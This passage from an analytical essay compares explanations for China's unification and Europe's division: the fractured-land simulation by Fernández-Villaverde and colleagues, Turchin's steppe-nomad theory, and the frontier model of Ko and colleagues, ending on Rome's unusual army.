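| σ | Use of overseas resources | 0.33 | Dupuy's military statistics |
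| θ for ruggedness | Stalemate and secession | T = 2 at the 90th percentile | Dupuy's military statistics |
| θ for heat, θ for cold | Stalemate and secession | T = 2 at the 90th percentile | Same scale as ruggedness |
| β | Secession | 0.00001 | Set low to limit the role of secession |

The terrain weights matter most for the fractured-land argument. They come from the military historian Trevor Dupuy, who used records of past battles to estimate how much different conditions helped each side. General staff colleges have used his results to calibrate war games. The Dupuy Institute's *The Defensive Value of Urban Terrain According to the QJM* (2022) lists a multiplier of 1.3 for a hasty defence and 1.5 for "rugged-mixed" terrain. Together they multiply a defender's strength by 1.95, so it fights about as well as an attacker with twice its numbers and would hold its ground against an equal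 attacker about two times in three. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues therefore set the ruggedness weight so that equal rivals reach a stalemate two times in three in a cell more rugged than 90 percent of the others. They gave heat and cold the same strength at their own 90th percentiles. A cell at the 90th percentile for both ruggedness and cold would have a terrain term of 4, and four in five wars there would end in stalemate.

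The authors also cite estimates by Engel for the battle of Iwo Jima and by Weiss for the American Civil War, both of which found that obstacles roughly doubled the effectiveness of the defence. Those armies had guns, whereas the simulation ends in 1500, before guns had transformed most wars. However, the authors found little sign in Dupuy's work that new weapons had favoured one kind of terrain over another.

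The step from Dupuy's factors to the contest function is harder to justify. The Dupuy Institute lists the factor of 1.3 for defending separately from terrain, so defenders on flat ground should benefit from it too, but in the model they don't. Every war on perfectly flat, temperate land ends with one side losing a cell, which probably exaggerates the difference between plains and mountains.

Dupuy's factors also help only the defender, while the terrain term reduces both sides' chances equally. Applied directly, those factors would give a polity with resources of 40 an effective strength of 78 when it defended rough land. An attacker with 60 would then win about 43 percent of the time, so terrain could make the weaker side the favourite. The model leaves out this advantage. A small mountain state in the simulation survives because wars over its land are rare and usually indecisive, though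 a much larger neighbour still has almost a one-in-three chance of taking a cell in each war where T is 2.

The figure for conflicts across the sea has weaker support. About 10 percent of the historical battles listed on Wikipedia were sea battles, but that count misses invasions by sea that were decided on land. William of Normandy, for example, crossed the Channel in 1066 without a naval battle and won England at Hastings. The authors looked for a more complete list of battles and didn't find one, but they report that the value makes little difference to their results.

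Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues had no direct measurement for β, the secession constant. They set it low because European states in the simulation tend to have irregular shapes, and a high value would have made secession the main cause of Europe's division. Their 2020 slides used 0.000005, half the later value, but that version had coarser rules. It covered 20,637 cells, treated sea channels as difficult terrain with a term of 2, and added a term of 1 for the ancient forests of central and northern Europe. The published model has no separate obstacle for forests, so it lacks one feature that would have made unification harder specifically in Europe.

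These rules make up the baseline version. The authors' preferred version keeps the same parameter values and adds rivers, the steppe, the fine windblown soil of north-west China, and the effects of climate on disease and farming. Chance decides each war, so two runs can produce quite different borders. The authors run each version 30 times and calculate the unification index for China and Europe in every period. To see how much the averages depend on luck, they draw 10,000 random samples of 30 from those runs, allowing repeats, and measure how much the average index varies between samples.

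## What the simulation shows and where it fails

In all 30 runs of the baseline version, China moved quickly towards a single state and Europe stayed divided. China's average unification index passed 0.5 after about 300 periods, or around the year 500, and was close to 1 by 1500. Europe's index was still about 0.2 at the end, which is the value for five states of equal size.

The timing is harder to judge. Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BCE, around period 156, long before the simulated index reached 0.5. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues still consider the speed realistic, because the early emperors did not hold the whole region that the index covers. When the Han dynasty replaced the Qin, five present-day southern provinces lay outside its control, and the last of them, Yunnan, joined the empire only in 1276. This is a fair point, but they also considered the speed realistic in their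 2020 version, where the index passed 0.75 after only about 250 periods, so the test isn't very demanding.

The simulation also produced the right kind of division in Europe, with several medium-sized states that grew at about the same rate, so none pulled far ahead of the rest. One run, presented as typical, ended with an almost unified Iberia, a large France, and separate states resembling England, Scotland and Ireland. These resemblances are only illustrations, since they were judged by eye and the simulation was meant to reproduce general patterns, not particular borders.

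### Removing the obstacles

To find out which features of the map mattered, the authors removed them in four experiments.

| Run | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | China unifies, Europe stays divided |
| No climate obstacles | Heat and cold no longer hinder armies | China unifies first, Europe ends more unified than in the baseline |
| No obstacles | Terrain, climate and sea no longer matter | China unifies first, Europe a few centuries later |
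| Uniform farmland | Every cell has a productivity of 0.5 | Almost the same as the baseline |
| No obstacles and uniform farmland | Both changes together | The two regions unify at a similar pace |

When the simulation was run with uniform farmland, the location of mountains, seas and extreme temperatures was enough to produce the contrast. When it was run without those obstacles, China still unified first, because its best farmland is more compact. The difference disappeared only when farmland was uniform and the obstacles were removed. The paper therefore calls topography "sufficient but not necessary" to explain China's unity and Europe's division.

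That description fits the order in which the two regions unified, but not Europe's lasting division. In the model, scattered farmland delayed Europe's unification but didn't prevent it. Without physical obstacles, an empire from eastern Europe eventually conquered the west, and Europe ended up much like China.

Removing obstacles also removed secession, because a cell with a terrain term of zero never breaks away. Every war then has a winner, and states lose land only through war. Two neighbouring states keep fighting until one is gone, so the only lasting outcome is a single state. The rules therefore guaranteed that Europe would eventually unify, and the location of farmland affected only how quickly.

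The 2020 version also includes a test with secession switched off and the obstacles kept, in which Europe stayed fragmented. Obstacles therefore seem to divide Europe mainly by slowing conquest, and secession is less important.

*Fractured-Land and Political Fragmentation*, a July 2020 draft by Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, described the broad hypothesis, which covers both terrain and farmland, as "necessary and sufficient, within our model". The published abstract drops "within our model". The draft's wording was more careful, because removing a cause from a simulation shows only whether the simulation needs it. Europe might have stayed divided for reasons that the model leaves out.

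Removing heat and cold as obstacles in the simulation lowered the median terrain term from 1.41 to 0.95 in China, but from 1.37 to 0.56 in Europe. Much of Europe's resistance to conquest in the baseline therefore came from low temperatures rather than the mountains and coasts that Diamond emphasised. This may partly explain why the flat North European Plain stays divided in the simulation. It isn't a very convincing reason, since the model uses average minimum temperatures over the whole year and armies could campaign in summer. China still unified faster than Europe without the climate obstacles, but the baseline probably exaggerates how hard Europe was to unite.

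### Changing the numbers

Further runs of the simulation tested whether the result depended on particular data or parameter values. One set varied the strength of the terrain obstacles from zero to four times the baseline. Both regions became less unified as the obstacles got stronger, but China remained more unified than Europe at every value. Another set made secession ten times as likely, so that a united Europe would have to annex about 900 cells every 250 years to replace its losses. Europe hardly consolidated in these runs, while China still reached a high degree of unification by 1500.

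China still unified first in every test that used other data or other rules for war. With an index of cropland suitability in place of potential crop yields, China unified a little earlier and Europe consolidated even more slowly. With estimates of land use in 1000 BCE in place of alluvial soil, China unified faster than in the baseline. Other tests changed how wars start, so that each cell fought the neighbour that offered the highest expected gain, or any neighbour with equal probability. In another test, a state could use fewer resources in a war when the route to the battlefield was more rugged.

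These checks make it unlikely that the contrast comes from one badly chosen number. They test the model's structure less well, because they all keep the rule that a state takes one cell at a time and immediately becomes stronger.

### Starting with a united Europe

Every baseline run starts with complete division, so the baseline shows how a region might unify for the first time. The historical puzzle is mostly about what happened after large empires collapsed. To study that, another version of the simulation includes random shocks, which stand for events such as climate disasters and civil wars. In each period, every state has a 1 in 200 chance of collapsing into single cells, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a general crisis in which all states collapse. In one example run of 4,000 periods, China alternated between unity and division. Europe occasionally had a dominant power, but never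 for long, and it never fully unified.

The next runs started from the political map of 250 CE, when Rome still dominated Europe and three kingdoms had replaced the Han. Europe usually became less unified over time and China more so, until China was the more unified of the two. If the Roman Empire collapsed, it never returned, whereas in China a new period of consolidation followed every collapse. In another set of runs, Europe started with a state the size and shape of Charlemagne's empire, and China started as seven separate regions. China still ended with the higher index every time.

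These results are the most relevant to why Rome had no successor. Under the model's rules, Europe ends up divided even if it doesn't start out that way. A large European state has a long border to defend and many cells that can secede, so it eventually loses even a big head start.

The model is less good at explaining how quickly China recovered. The Sui reunified China 369 years after the Han fell, and the Song took power 53 years after the end of the Tang. In the simulation, a collapse leaves only single cells, each about 50 kilometres across, and in the baseline China took about 1,500 years to get from there to an index of 0.5. Low early productivity can't be the main reason for the slow pace, because the run with uniform farmland gave almost the same result. If rebuilding after a shock takes a similar time, the model can explain why China could be reunified but not why it happened so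 fast. Real conquerors took over provinces that already had officials and tax registers, but nothing comparable survives a collapse in the simulation.

### Rome and the rest of Eurasia

The baseline never produced anything like the Roman Empire, so the authors tried to create one. To represent the favourable climate of Roman times, they first raised the productivity of every cell around the Mediterranean by a quarter, or to the European median if that was higher. The region's unification index still peaked at about 0.2. They then tripled the effective strength in war of any state that began in Latium, the area around Rome. Such states often took large parts of Italy and the Balkans, but went no further.

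The two changes together had a much larger effect than either one alone, and the index reached 0.5 by the end, in 1500. Even so, the resulting empires rarely matched Rome's borders and did not regularly extend beyond the Alps. They also formed later than the real Rome, which controlled the whole Mediterranean coast by about period 200.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues conclude that Rome's rise was a highly contingent, one-off event. Koyama, a co-author, describes it differently in the review of Scheidel's book, as "overdetermined" after a certain point by geography, climate and institutions. The two views are compatible if luck mattered early on and Rome's advantages then accumulated. But the simulation can't show that Rome was lucky. When a model rarely produces an event that did happen, either the event was unlikely or the model leaves out something that caused it. Tripling Rome's strength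 is a crude substitute for the institutions that let it raise large armies.

The simulation does better with the rest of Eurasia. Large states regularly formed in northern India and the Middle East, although neither region unified completely. In India, the rugged Deccan plateau and the heat of the south held back expansion from the north. Deserts and rough terrain had a similar effect in the Middle East. Southeast Asia was even more fragmented than Europe, and its largest states rarely exceeded 100 cells, an area slightly smaller than Laos.

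The result for India improves on Diamond's version of the theory, which does not easily explain the large empires there. In the simulation, a region can be hard to unite as a whole and still contain a core large enough to support an empire.

However, these comparisons don't separate the fractured-land explanation from its main rival, Turchin's theory, because the two make similar predictions for much of Eurasia. Turchin groups western Europe with Southeast Asia and southern India as regions sheltered from the steppe, and expects few large empires in any of them. The Middle East provides some evidence for Turchin's theory, since large states were rare there in the 2020 version until cells near the steppe were given an advantage in war.

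### Africa and the Americas

Outside Eurasia, the baseline simulation was badly wrong. It produced large states in every part of sub-Saharan Africa, but according to the paper, Ethiopia had the only large and lasting agrarian state there before 1500. In the Americas, it produced empires in Argentina and the eastern United States, but the most advanced states were in Mesoamerica and the Andes.

The paper traces both errors to the farming data. For Africa, the crop database overestimates productivity in hot regions and doesn't account for diseases that killed livestock and people. The researchers reduced the productivity of hot cells and prevented African states from conquering one another until about 250 BCE, to allow for the slower spread of farming technology. Most of the large states then disappeared, and only southern Africa still occasionally produced one larger than France.

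For the Americas, the baseline assumed that farmers everywhere could grow maize from 1000 BCE. Maize in fact spread slowly from Mexico, and people without iron tools struggled to break up the thick prairie sod. The corrected version let cells conquer one another only after maize had reached them, and it raised productivity in the parts of Peru where farmers used guano (seabird droppings) as fertiliser. Larger states then appeared in the Andes, on the Pacific coast and in Mesoamerica.

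All of these corrections have independent historical support, and none of them changed the results for Eurasia. But the authors chose them after seeing which predictions had failed, and each one moves the results closer to what happened. Guano, for example, raises productivity close to where the Inca Empire arose. The corrections therefore fit the model to known outcomes more than they test it. A proper test would require fixing the corrections first and then predicting something not used to choose them. The authors come closest to this when they suggest that archaeologists may find other complex societies in the Americas, like those already uncovered in northern Bolivia, but this prediction is too loose to be much of a test.

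The paper acknowledges this and describes the model as a way to measure what the simple theory lacks. The failures in Africa and the Americas don't refute the explanation for China and Europe, since the contrast between those two regions still appears in the simulation when farmland is uniform. But they show that the map and the rules of conquest aren't enough for a general theory of where large states form. It also matters when farming and technology arrived.

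### Where Chinese unification begins

Turchin's main objection is that the simulated unifiers of China start in the wrong place. In the 2020 version, most began near the east coast, between the mouths of the Yangtze and the Liao. Only 1 of 49 began near Xi'an in the north-west, which Turchin describes as historically the most common starting point. Turchin thinks such a large mismatch casts serious doubt on the whole result.

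The mismatch is too large to be due to chance. In the paper's own list of the ten dynasties that ruled most or all of China, three (the Qin, Sui and Tang) began on the middle Yellow River, the area that includes Xi'an. If each dynasty independently had a 1 in 49 chance of starting there, three or more would do so only about once in 1,100 tries. This figure is rough because the Tang took over from the Sui, so their origins were not independent.

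The published baseline has the same problem. Every simulated unification began on one of three neighbouring plains: the Central Plain, the Jianghan Plain on the middle Yangtze, or the Yangtze delta. By the paper's list, five of the ten dynasties originated elsewhere, including the Yuan in Mongolia and the Qing in Manchuria.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues address this by adding loess and the steppe. Loess is a soft, stoneless soil that farmers could work with primitive tools, and deep deposits of it lie near Xi'an. Cells with deep loess get the same early advantage as cells with alluvial soil. For the steppe, one run makes cells easier to conquer and triples the effective strength of states that begin in the eastern steppe. Another run sets the productivity of every steppe cell to a third of the Chinese median, because people there lived by herding.

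With these additions, the starting points also included the plain around Xi'an and the area covering eastern Mongolia and Manchuria. China unified slightly faster than in the baseline, while Europe stayed divided.

This is only a partial answer to Turchin. Loess is a reasonable addition, since its advantages for early farmers are well known. But the paper names the new starting points without stating how many runs began at each, so we can't tell whether unification from Xi'an became common or only possible. The steppe advantage is also generous. The paper gives a factor of three as the largest plausible difference, because farming states sometimes defeated nomad armies.

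The steppe runs give some support to both sides of the main question. China unified in the baseline without any special role for nomads, so in the model the steppe affects where unification begins more than whether it happens. But the simulation doesn't test Turchin's argument that the threat from nomads pushed farming societies to form larger states. It gives nomads stronger armies, but farmers can't respond by cooperating more closely or building a stronger government.

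The Mongol Empire is another difficult case. To represent the unusually good climate of the thirteenth century, one version of the simulation triples the productivity of the eastern steppe. It also keeps the threefold advantage in war. A single empire then spans the steppe in only 1 of 30 runs. The paper describes this as a fairly good result, because the real empire stayed undivided for only about 25 years. That is reasonable, but it makes the model hard to prove wrong, because any empire it fails to produce can be explained as a rare accident.

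### What the model leaves out

Thirty runs are enough to show a large difference between two averages, but not to measure the chance of a rare outcome. If Europe unified in none of 30 runs, its true chance of unifying in the model could still be almost 10 percent, because an outcome with that probability would fail to appear in 30 runs about one time in 20. Drawing 10,000 samples from the same 30 runs doesn't help with this. A 1 percent chance of a united Europe and a 10 percent chance would support quite different views of how much luck was involved.

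The difficulty of crossing each kind of terrain also never changes. Governments in the model can't build roads or canals, so a dynasty can't make the country easier for its successors to unite, as the Sui did with the Grand Canal. People don't become attached to a state either. A border cell that has belonged to the same state for a thousand years is as likely to secede as one conquered in the previous period, if the terrain and the border are the same. The paper suggests adding a shared identity that develops over time, as when the conquered peoples of Italy came to see themselves as Romans. This would probably help any long-lasting state, so it could strengthen China's unity but also the separate identities of France and Spain.

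The simulation also holds military technology fixed. The authors argue that their results show Hoffman's tournament, in which rivalry eliminated weak states and improved the weapons of the rest, isn't needed to explain the contrast between Europe and China. That is true up to 1500, if one accepts the other assumptions. But Europe stayed divided for another five centuries, while ships, guns and railways made its seas and mountains easier to cross. The simulation stops in 1500, so it provides no evidence about why the division lasted after that.

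States in the simulation also don't act strategically, mainly because modeling strategy would have made it too slow to run. The authors expect that adding strategy would widen the gap between Europe and China. They reason that several European states of similar size could combine against the strongest, while a northern Chinese state would soon be too powerful to be worth resisting. This is plausible, but they haven't simulated it. Their argument also assumes that the northern state has already formed, but an alliance would have had its best chance before then.

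Finally, evidence from China raises doubts about how wars work in the model. Chen and Ma compiled yearly data on regimes and wars from 221 BCE to 1911. They found that internal rebellions and wars between nomads and farming states strengthened unification, while wars between farming states entrenched division. In the baseline simulation, however, wars between neighbouring farming states unify China.

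The finding is inconclusive. Farming states can fight each other only when there is more than one, so such wars would coincide with division even if they did nothing to cause it. Wars can also change little in the model, since two large states of equal strength can fight for centuries without a clear winner. Still, the data suggest that it mattered whom a Chinese state was fighting, whereas in the baseline enemies differ only in the resources they control.

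## The threat from the steppe

Turchin argues that farming peoples beside the steppe built large states because small ones could not withstand mounted nomads. Western Europe was far enough from the grassland for small states to last. Adding nomads to the fractured-land simulation barely changed how far China unified, but farming states in that model could not respond to the threat, so it did not test the theory's central claim.

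### Why nomads were strong

The steppe runs about 7,000 kilometres from Manchuria to Wallachia, in present-day Romania. Its people lived by herding, and after they developed horse riding, around 1000 BCE, the skills they used for herding also served them in war. Turchin calls horses the most important military technology of ancient and medieval times, and nomads had plenty of them. Steppe horses were also unusually hardy, as Ko and colleagues note, so a farming state could not easily breed cavalry horses of the same quality.

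Nomads could also send nearly all their men to war. In a farming society, soldiers had to be fed while producing no food, and Koyama estimates that armies normally made up less than 1 percent of the population, or 3 to 4 percent of adult men. These figures imply that adult men were at least a quarter of the population, so a nomadic people of one million could in principle field at least 250,000 riders, as many as a farming society of 25 million.

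Beating such an army did not end the threat, because the steppe had no towns to capture and nomads could move their herds out of reach. The historian Owen Lattimore called this their "indefinite margin of retreat". Russia cut off the escape route when it expanded into Central Asia in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and the Qing then conquered the last major nomadic empire in 1755. Nomads also had a recurring reason to attack, because a drought or cold spell could kill their herds and leave them short of food.

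This strength depended on grass. According to Koyama, Mongol armies needed about ten horses per man to stay mobile, so 10,000 riders needed grazing for 100,000 horses. Central and western Europe could not supply that much grazing. Southern China was also poor horse country, and the Mongols did not conquer it until 1279, 45 years after taking the north. Distance from the steppe therefore made conquest slower and harder, but not impossible.

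### Empires in pairs

The anthropologist Thomas Barfield explained large nomadic states as "shadow empires". Herders wanted grain, cloth and other goods from farmers, and got them by raiding, extortion or trade on forced terms. A rich neighboring empire gave the tribes a reason to unite, because a large confederation could demand more than a single tribe could.

Turchin adds that a confederation on the steppe in turn pushed farmers to form larger states, which could pay for bigger armies. A larger state was a richer target and a more dangerous enemy, so the nomads had to form still larger confederations. Turchin calls the resulting pairs "mirror empires". Farmers also saw the nomads as alien in language, religion and way of life, which in Turchin's view made it easier for the farmers to cooperate with one another.

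The pressure then spread beyond the frontier. Farming states adopted cavalry and used it against their other neighbours, who had to adopt it too or risk defeat. Large states should therefore be most common beside the steppe and rarer farther from it.

Turchin (2009), in *A theory for formation of large empires*, checked this against more than sixty "mega-empires", states that controlled at least a million square kilometres at some point between 3000 BCE and 1800 CE. Over 90 percent arose in or next to the dry belt from the Sahara to the Gobi. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of early Old World farmers lived near the belt. Egypt and Mesopotamia are both beside it, and people there had farmed for thousands of years before anyone fought on horseback. The belt is also much larger than the steppe.

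The regions sheltered from the steppe are better evidence. Western Europe, Southeast Asia and southern India differ widely in climate, crops, religion and terrain, yet large empires did not keep re-forming in any of them. Northern India, which is connected to the steppe by open shrubland, had more large empires. Rome is an exception, since it grew from central Italy into one of the largest empires of its time. Turchin limits his claim that European states stayed small to the period after Rome fell, and presents the steppe as only one cause of mega-empires.

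### Testing the effect of distance

In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013), Turchin and colleagues built the theory into a simulation of Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. Its farming communities could gain or lose "ultrasocial" traits, meaning norms and institutions that let millions of strangers cooperate. These traits were a burden to maintain but helped hold large states together. Military techniques spread outwards from the steppe and made war more intense, which favoured communities with more of the traits. The researchers compared how much of the time each area belonged to a large state in the simulation and on historical maps. The model accounted for up to 65 percent of the variation between areas.

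That is a good fit for a simple model, but the steppe may not explain much of it, because a quite different mechanism can produce nearly the same map. Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World*, reports that an earlier model without any nomads accounted for 60 percent. In that model, states expanded to the limit of their supply lines, then split when the warrior elite grew too large for the available land.

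Timing is a better way to tell them apart. The largest states grew rapidly after about 600 BCE, when the Persian, Mauryan, Han and Roman empires appeared. Bennett points out that the 2013 model misses this jump because it starts nomad pressure along the whole steppe in 1500 BCE, centuries too early. It also generates thousands of tiny, short-lived states that don't appear in the historical record. Bennett's earlier model did no better on timing, even though it doubled every state's military efficiency in 700 BCE, and it failed to produce several of the largest empires.

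Bennett's 2022 model combines the two approaches. About fifty nomadic tribes occupy the steppe, and those north of the Black Sea and the Caspian invent horse cavalry in 1000 BCE. Cavalry then spreads from tribe to tribe, so farming regions come under pressure at different dates. States that face strong nomads get better at supplying armies far from their base, so they can grow larger. With these rules, the simulated states grow at roughly the right times. However, Bennett assumed that pressure from nomads makes states more efficient, so the model shows only that this mechanism could explain the timing. Bennett also had to add several regional improvements in farming and warfare to match the historical record. He concludes that new states mostly came from the collapse of old ones.

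Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020), in *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe*, used statistics instead of a simulation. They mapped the largest societies over 3,000 years and tested several possible predictors, allowing for the similarity of neighbouring areas. Large societies were more common near the steppe and where people had farmed for longer, but the land's potential for productive farming didn't predict them. This supports Turchin's theory over explanations based on rich soil. It also partly resolves the problem of Egypt and Mesopotamia, because the length of time people had farmed is a separate predictor. But distance from the steppe is only a stand-in for the intensity of war, and places near the steppe were also closer to the main overland routes across Eurasia, along which methods of government could have spread as well as cavalry.

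### A threat from one side or from several

Turchin's theory is about how severe the threat was, but Ko and colleagues argue that its direction mattered too. Before 1800, every major invasion of China came from the north, since mountains, rainforest and ocean protected the other sides. Western Europe faced Vikings from the north, Arabs and Berbers from the south, and Magyars and others from the east. Each of these enemies was weaker than the nomads on China's border, but no single army could be close to all of them.

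The paper's model reduces a continent to a line of length 1, with taxpayers spread evenly along it. An invader attacks at one end or at both. The attack would cause damage Λ at the frontier and less farther inland. At distance t from the frontier, the damage is

Λ − αt

A state has one main army, of size M, based at its capital. The army's strength at distance t from the capital is

M − βt²

and its cost is θM², so an army twice as large costs four times as much. The army stops the invasion at the first point where it is at least as strong as the attack, and everyone behind that point is safe. If less than a share δ of the continent is safe, there is a revolution. A single empire therefore looks for the cheapest army that protects exactly δ.

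Against a serious threat from one side, it puts its capital at the edge of the protected area, a distance of 1 − δ from the frontier, and needs

M = Λ − α(1 − δ)

Against a serious threat from both sides, the best place for the capital is the centre, and the empire needs

M = Λ − α(1 − δ)/2 + βδ²/4

The last term is the strength the army loses marching from the centre to either edge of the protected area. The unprotected land is now divided between the two ends, so the empire also has to stop each attack closer to the frontier, where the attack is stronger.

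The paper has no worked example, so this one uses invented numbers. Suppose the whole continent yields tax revenue of 1, α and θ are 1, β is 4, and rulers must protect 80 percent of the population. Two rival states would each control half the line and collect 0.5.

| Threat | One empire | Two states |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, from one side (Λ = 1.1) | Army of 0.90 costs 0.81, so it survives | The exposed state needs at least the same army, so it fails |
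| Weaker, from both sides (Λ = 0.6) | Army of 1.14 costs 1.30, so it fails | Each needs an army of at least 0.50, costing 0.25, so both survive |

Under the strong threat, an exposed state would have to spend 0.81 out of a revenue of 0.5. The empire faces the same bill, but it can also tax the people at the safe end. Under the weaker threat, each of two states can keep its army near its own frontier. (Competition over the border between them draws the capitals inwards and raises the cost slightly, but both can still pay.)

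The explanation depends on the threats differing both in strength and in the number of sides they come from. An empire and a pair of states could both survive the weaker threat if it came from only one side, but neither could survive the strong threat if it came from both.

The result also depends on β, which measures how much strength an army loses with distance. If β were 1 instead of 4, the empire would need an army of only 0.66 against the weaker two-sided threat. That army would cost 0.44, and the empire would survive. Ko and colleagues defend a high β by citing the eleventh-century Chinese scholar Shen Kuo, who calculated that a soldier needed one porter to march for 18 days and three to march for 31.

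The paper argues that an empire could not safely keep a large army on each frontier, because a general with an army as strong as the emperor's was likely to rebel. The Tang emperor Xuanzong gave frontier commanders wide powers, and the most powerful of them, An Lushan, revolted in 755. Early in the Ming dynasty, the prince who coordinated the northern defences won a civil war against the emperor in the south, then moved the capital to Beijing to keep direct control of the border army. Adding smaller bases under a dominant central army doesn't change the model's results.

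A larger gap is that the model takes the number of states as given. It can show which arrangement rulers could afford, but not how several states would become one. An exposed state that ran out of money might be conquered by its neighbour, join it voluntarily or fall to the nomads, and only the first two lead to unification by a farming state.

### The evidence from China

The model predicts that an empire with one dangerous frontier will put its capital near that frontier, even if most people live elsewhere. One of two northern cities, Chang'an (now Xi'an) or Beijing, was the capital for 1,187 of the 1,418 years in which Ko and colleagues count China as unified. Under the Han, only about 4 percent of the population lived in the region around Chang'an, compared with 60 percent in the centre and east. Defence explains these locations better than economic convenience does.

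Turchin's main evidence from China is that all but one of its unifications began in the north or north-west. The Yangtze delta had more productive farmland, so wealth alone should have favoured the south. But "north" is a broad category. Of the ten dynasties that Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues list, five began on the Central Plain or beside the Yangtze. If only one of those is Turchin's exception, the other four started in farming country well inside the frontier. Two more, the Yuan and the Qing, came to power through Mongol and Manchu conquest rather than through farmers uniting in their own defence.

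Ko and colleagues also tested the theory with records of nomad attacks in each decade from 220 BCE to 1839. There were 2.5 attacks per decade on average. An additional attack went with a 1.2-point fall in the probability that China was unified in the same decade, and a rise of almost 2 points in the next one. This fits the idea that an invasion first breaks up weak states and then favours a larger one. Since unity tended to persist, the small net gain accumulated over time:

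(−0.012 + 0.0196) / (1 − 0.906 + 0.283 − 0.256) ≈ 0.063

After accounting for how strongly unity in the previous three decades predicted unity in the current one, each additional attack per decade was associated with a long-run increase of 6.3 percentage points in the probability of unification. A second method, which also accounts for the effect of unification on the number of attacks, gives 8.3 points.

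These estimates are less solid than they look. The simple correlation between attacks and unity in the same decade is −0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. The long-run figure is the difference in size between two small effects of opposite sign, multiplied by about eight. Each effect has a standard error of 0.006, so if their errors were independent, the difference of 0.0076 would have a standard error of about 0.0085. The paper shows that the two effects are unlikely both to be zero, but this doesn't show that the positive one is larger. A third estimate, of 20.4 points, uses droughts and floods to isolate attacks caused by bad weather. The paper advises caution about it because bad weather could also have affected Chinese politics directly, for example by ruining harvests and tax revenue.

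### Whether large states create their own nomads

Hoffman argues that the steppe theory reverses cause and effect. A state that keeps growing will eventually reach land too dry to farm, where herders and raiders live. It has a nomad frontier because it is large, and Hoffman thinks politics made it large.

Rome fits this description, since it expanded from central Italy until it bordered deserts and steppe peoples. Northern China fits it less well, because its steppe frontier existed before the empire did. During the Warring States period (475–221 BCE), Qin, Zhao and Yan all bordered the steppe, and each built long walls that Qin later joined into the first Great Wall. The frontier also roughly follows the line where rainfall becomes too low for farming, and no Chinese ruler could move that line.

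The data on attacks also count against Hoffman. When the test allows for effects in both directions, a decade of unity was followed by about two fewer attacks in the next decade, and over thirty years the effects almost cancelled out. A China that stayed unified would have faced about as many attacks as one that stayed divided. *Rise of the war machines* (2021), a study of military technology over almost 10,000 years, provides some indirect evidence against him too. Horse riding and ironworking strongly predicted new military technology, while the size and population of states made little difference. Cavalry warfare therefore doesn't seem to have been a product of large states.

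Hoffman's argument is stronger when applied to the size of the threat. A count of attacks gives a raid the same weight as a Mongol invasion. Barfield argues that the largest nomadic confederations formed because there was a rich empire to extort, so on his account unification helped create the most dangerous nomads. The first great steppe empire fits this order, since the Xiongnu built it around 209 BCE, about twelve years after Qin finished unifying China. Raids by smaller groups could have hardened Qin earlier, but a rival steppe empire cannot have caused that first unification. Turchin's feedback loop is compatible with this because either side can grow first, but something else must then have started the loop.

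### Frontiers without unity

The Warring States also count against the idea of pooled defence. Qin, Zhao and Yan faced nomads for generations without merging, and kept separate walls until Qin conquered the other two. Later pressure from the steppe often kept China divided. Nomads governed the Central Plain from 317 to 589, most of the long division after the Han. The Khitan, Jurchen and Mongols of the Song period were among the strongest enemies China ever faced. They held part or all of the north, and the Song never recovered it.

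Supporters of the theory can answer that China did reunify both times, in 589 under a dynasty from the north-west and in 1279 under the Mongols. But few histories could count against the theory if unification supports it whether farmers achieve it in self-defence or nomads impose it, and even after a delay of up to three centuries. Ko and colleagues also accept that the theory cannot explain why China's periods of division became much shorter after 1300, or why the number of European states kept rising after 1100, when most outside threats had receded.

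Their account of Europe also depends on who counts as an outsider. They treat the Vikings as an external threat because their religion and culture were different, but treat later Swedish and Danish campaigns as wars between European states. If the Vikings are not counted as outsiders, western Europe's external threats came mainly from the south and east.

Eastern Europe is the most useful comparison, because it was much closer to the steppe. In an earlier draft of their paper, *Unified China; Divided Europe*, Ko, Koyama and Sng note that larger empires did arise there, as the theory predicts. The published paper also cites the economist Murat Iyigun's finding that the Ottoman threat between 1410 and 1700 made wars among eastern European states less frequent, while the map of the region became more consolidated. But the same pressure did not produce the same result everywhere. Crimean Tatars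 repeatedly raided both Russia and Poland in the sixteenth century. Russia became one of the largest empires in history, while Poland-Lithuania had been divided among its neighbours by the end of the eighteenth century. Turchin attributes its collapse to a loss of cooperation within the state.

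## Why Rome had no successor

The Roman Empire is an exception to both main geographical explanations. It arose far from the steppe, and the fractured-land simulation produced nothing like it without a lot of help. Scheidel, who calls Rome's success a bigger anomaly than all the later failures to repeat it, argues that if Rome succeeded only because of conditions that never returned, its success needs more explaining than the division that followed.

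*Escape from Rome* examines what made the Roman conquests possible, then goes through seven later occasions, from the sixth century to the early nineteenth, when someone might have built a comparable empire in Europe. Scheidel concludes that no small change to events would have produced such an empire.

### What Rome had

Rome began at the edge of an older system of states. Cities and kingdoms had been spreading from the Fertile Crescent for several thousand years, and from about 1500 BCE the great powers at the centre regularly fought and bargained with one another. This system was very slow to reach the central and western Mediterranean, so Rome could fight its Italian neighbours for centuries without a great power interfering.

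Rome used that time to build an unusually large army. Koyama explains that Rome granted citizenship generously, drew soldiers from its Italian allies, and conscripted its own citizens where other states would have taxed them. Koyama compares the system to a criminal gang that compensates its victims by including them in the next crime. The allies shared in the gains of each new war, which gave them a reason to stay loyal and Rome a reason to keep fighting. Rome was at war in 291 of the 310 years from 410 to 101 BCE.

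Koyama's estimates show how unusual the resulting army was.

| State | Year | Population | Army | Share in the army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Republic | 225 BCE | 3 million | 160,000 | 5.3% |
| Roman Empire | 100 CE | 60 million | 360,000 | 0.6% |
| France | 1695 | 20 million | 400,000 | 2% |
| Qing China | 1700 | 150 million | 800,000 | 0.5% |
| Sweden | 1707 | 1.4 million | 120,000 | 8.5% |
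| Prussia | 1750 | 3.75 million | 150,000 | 4% |

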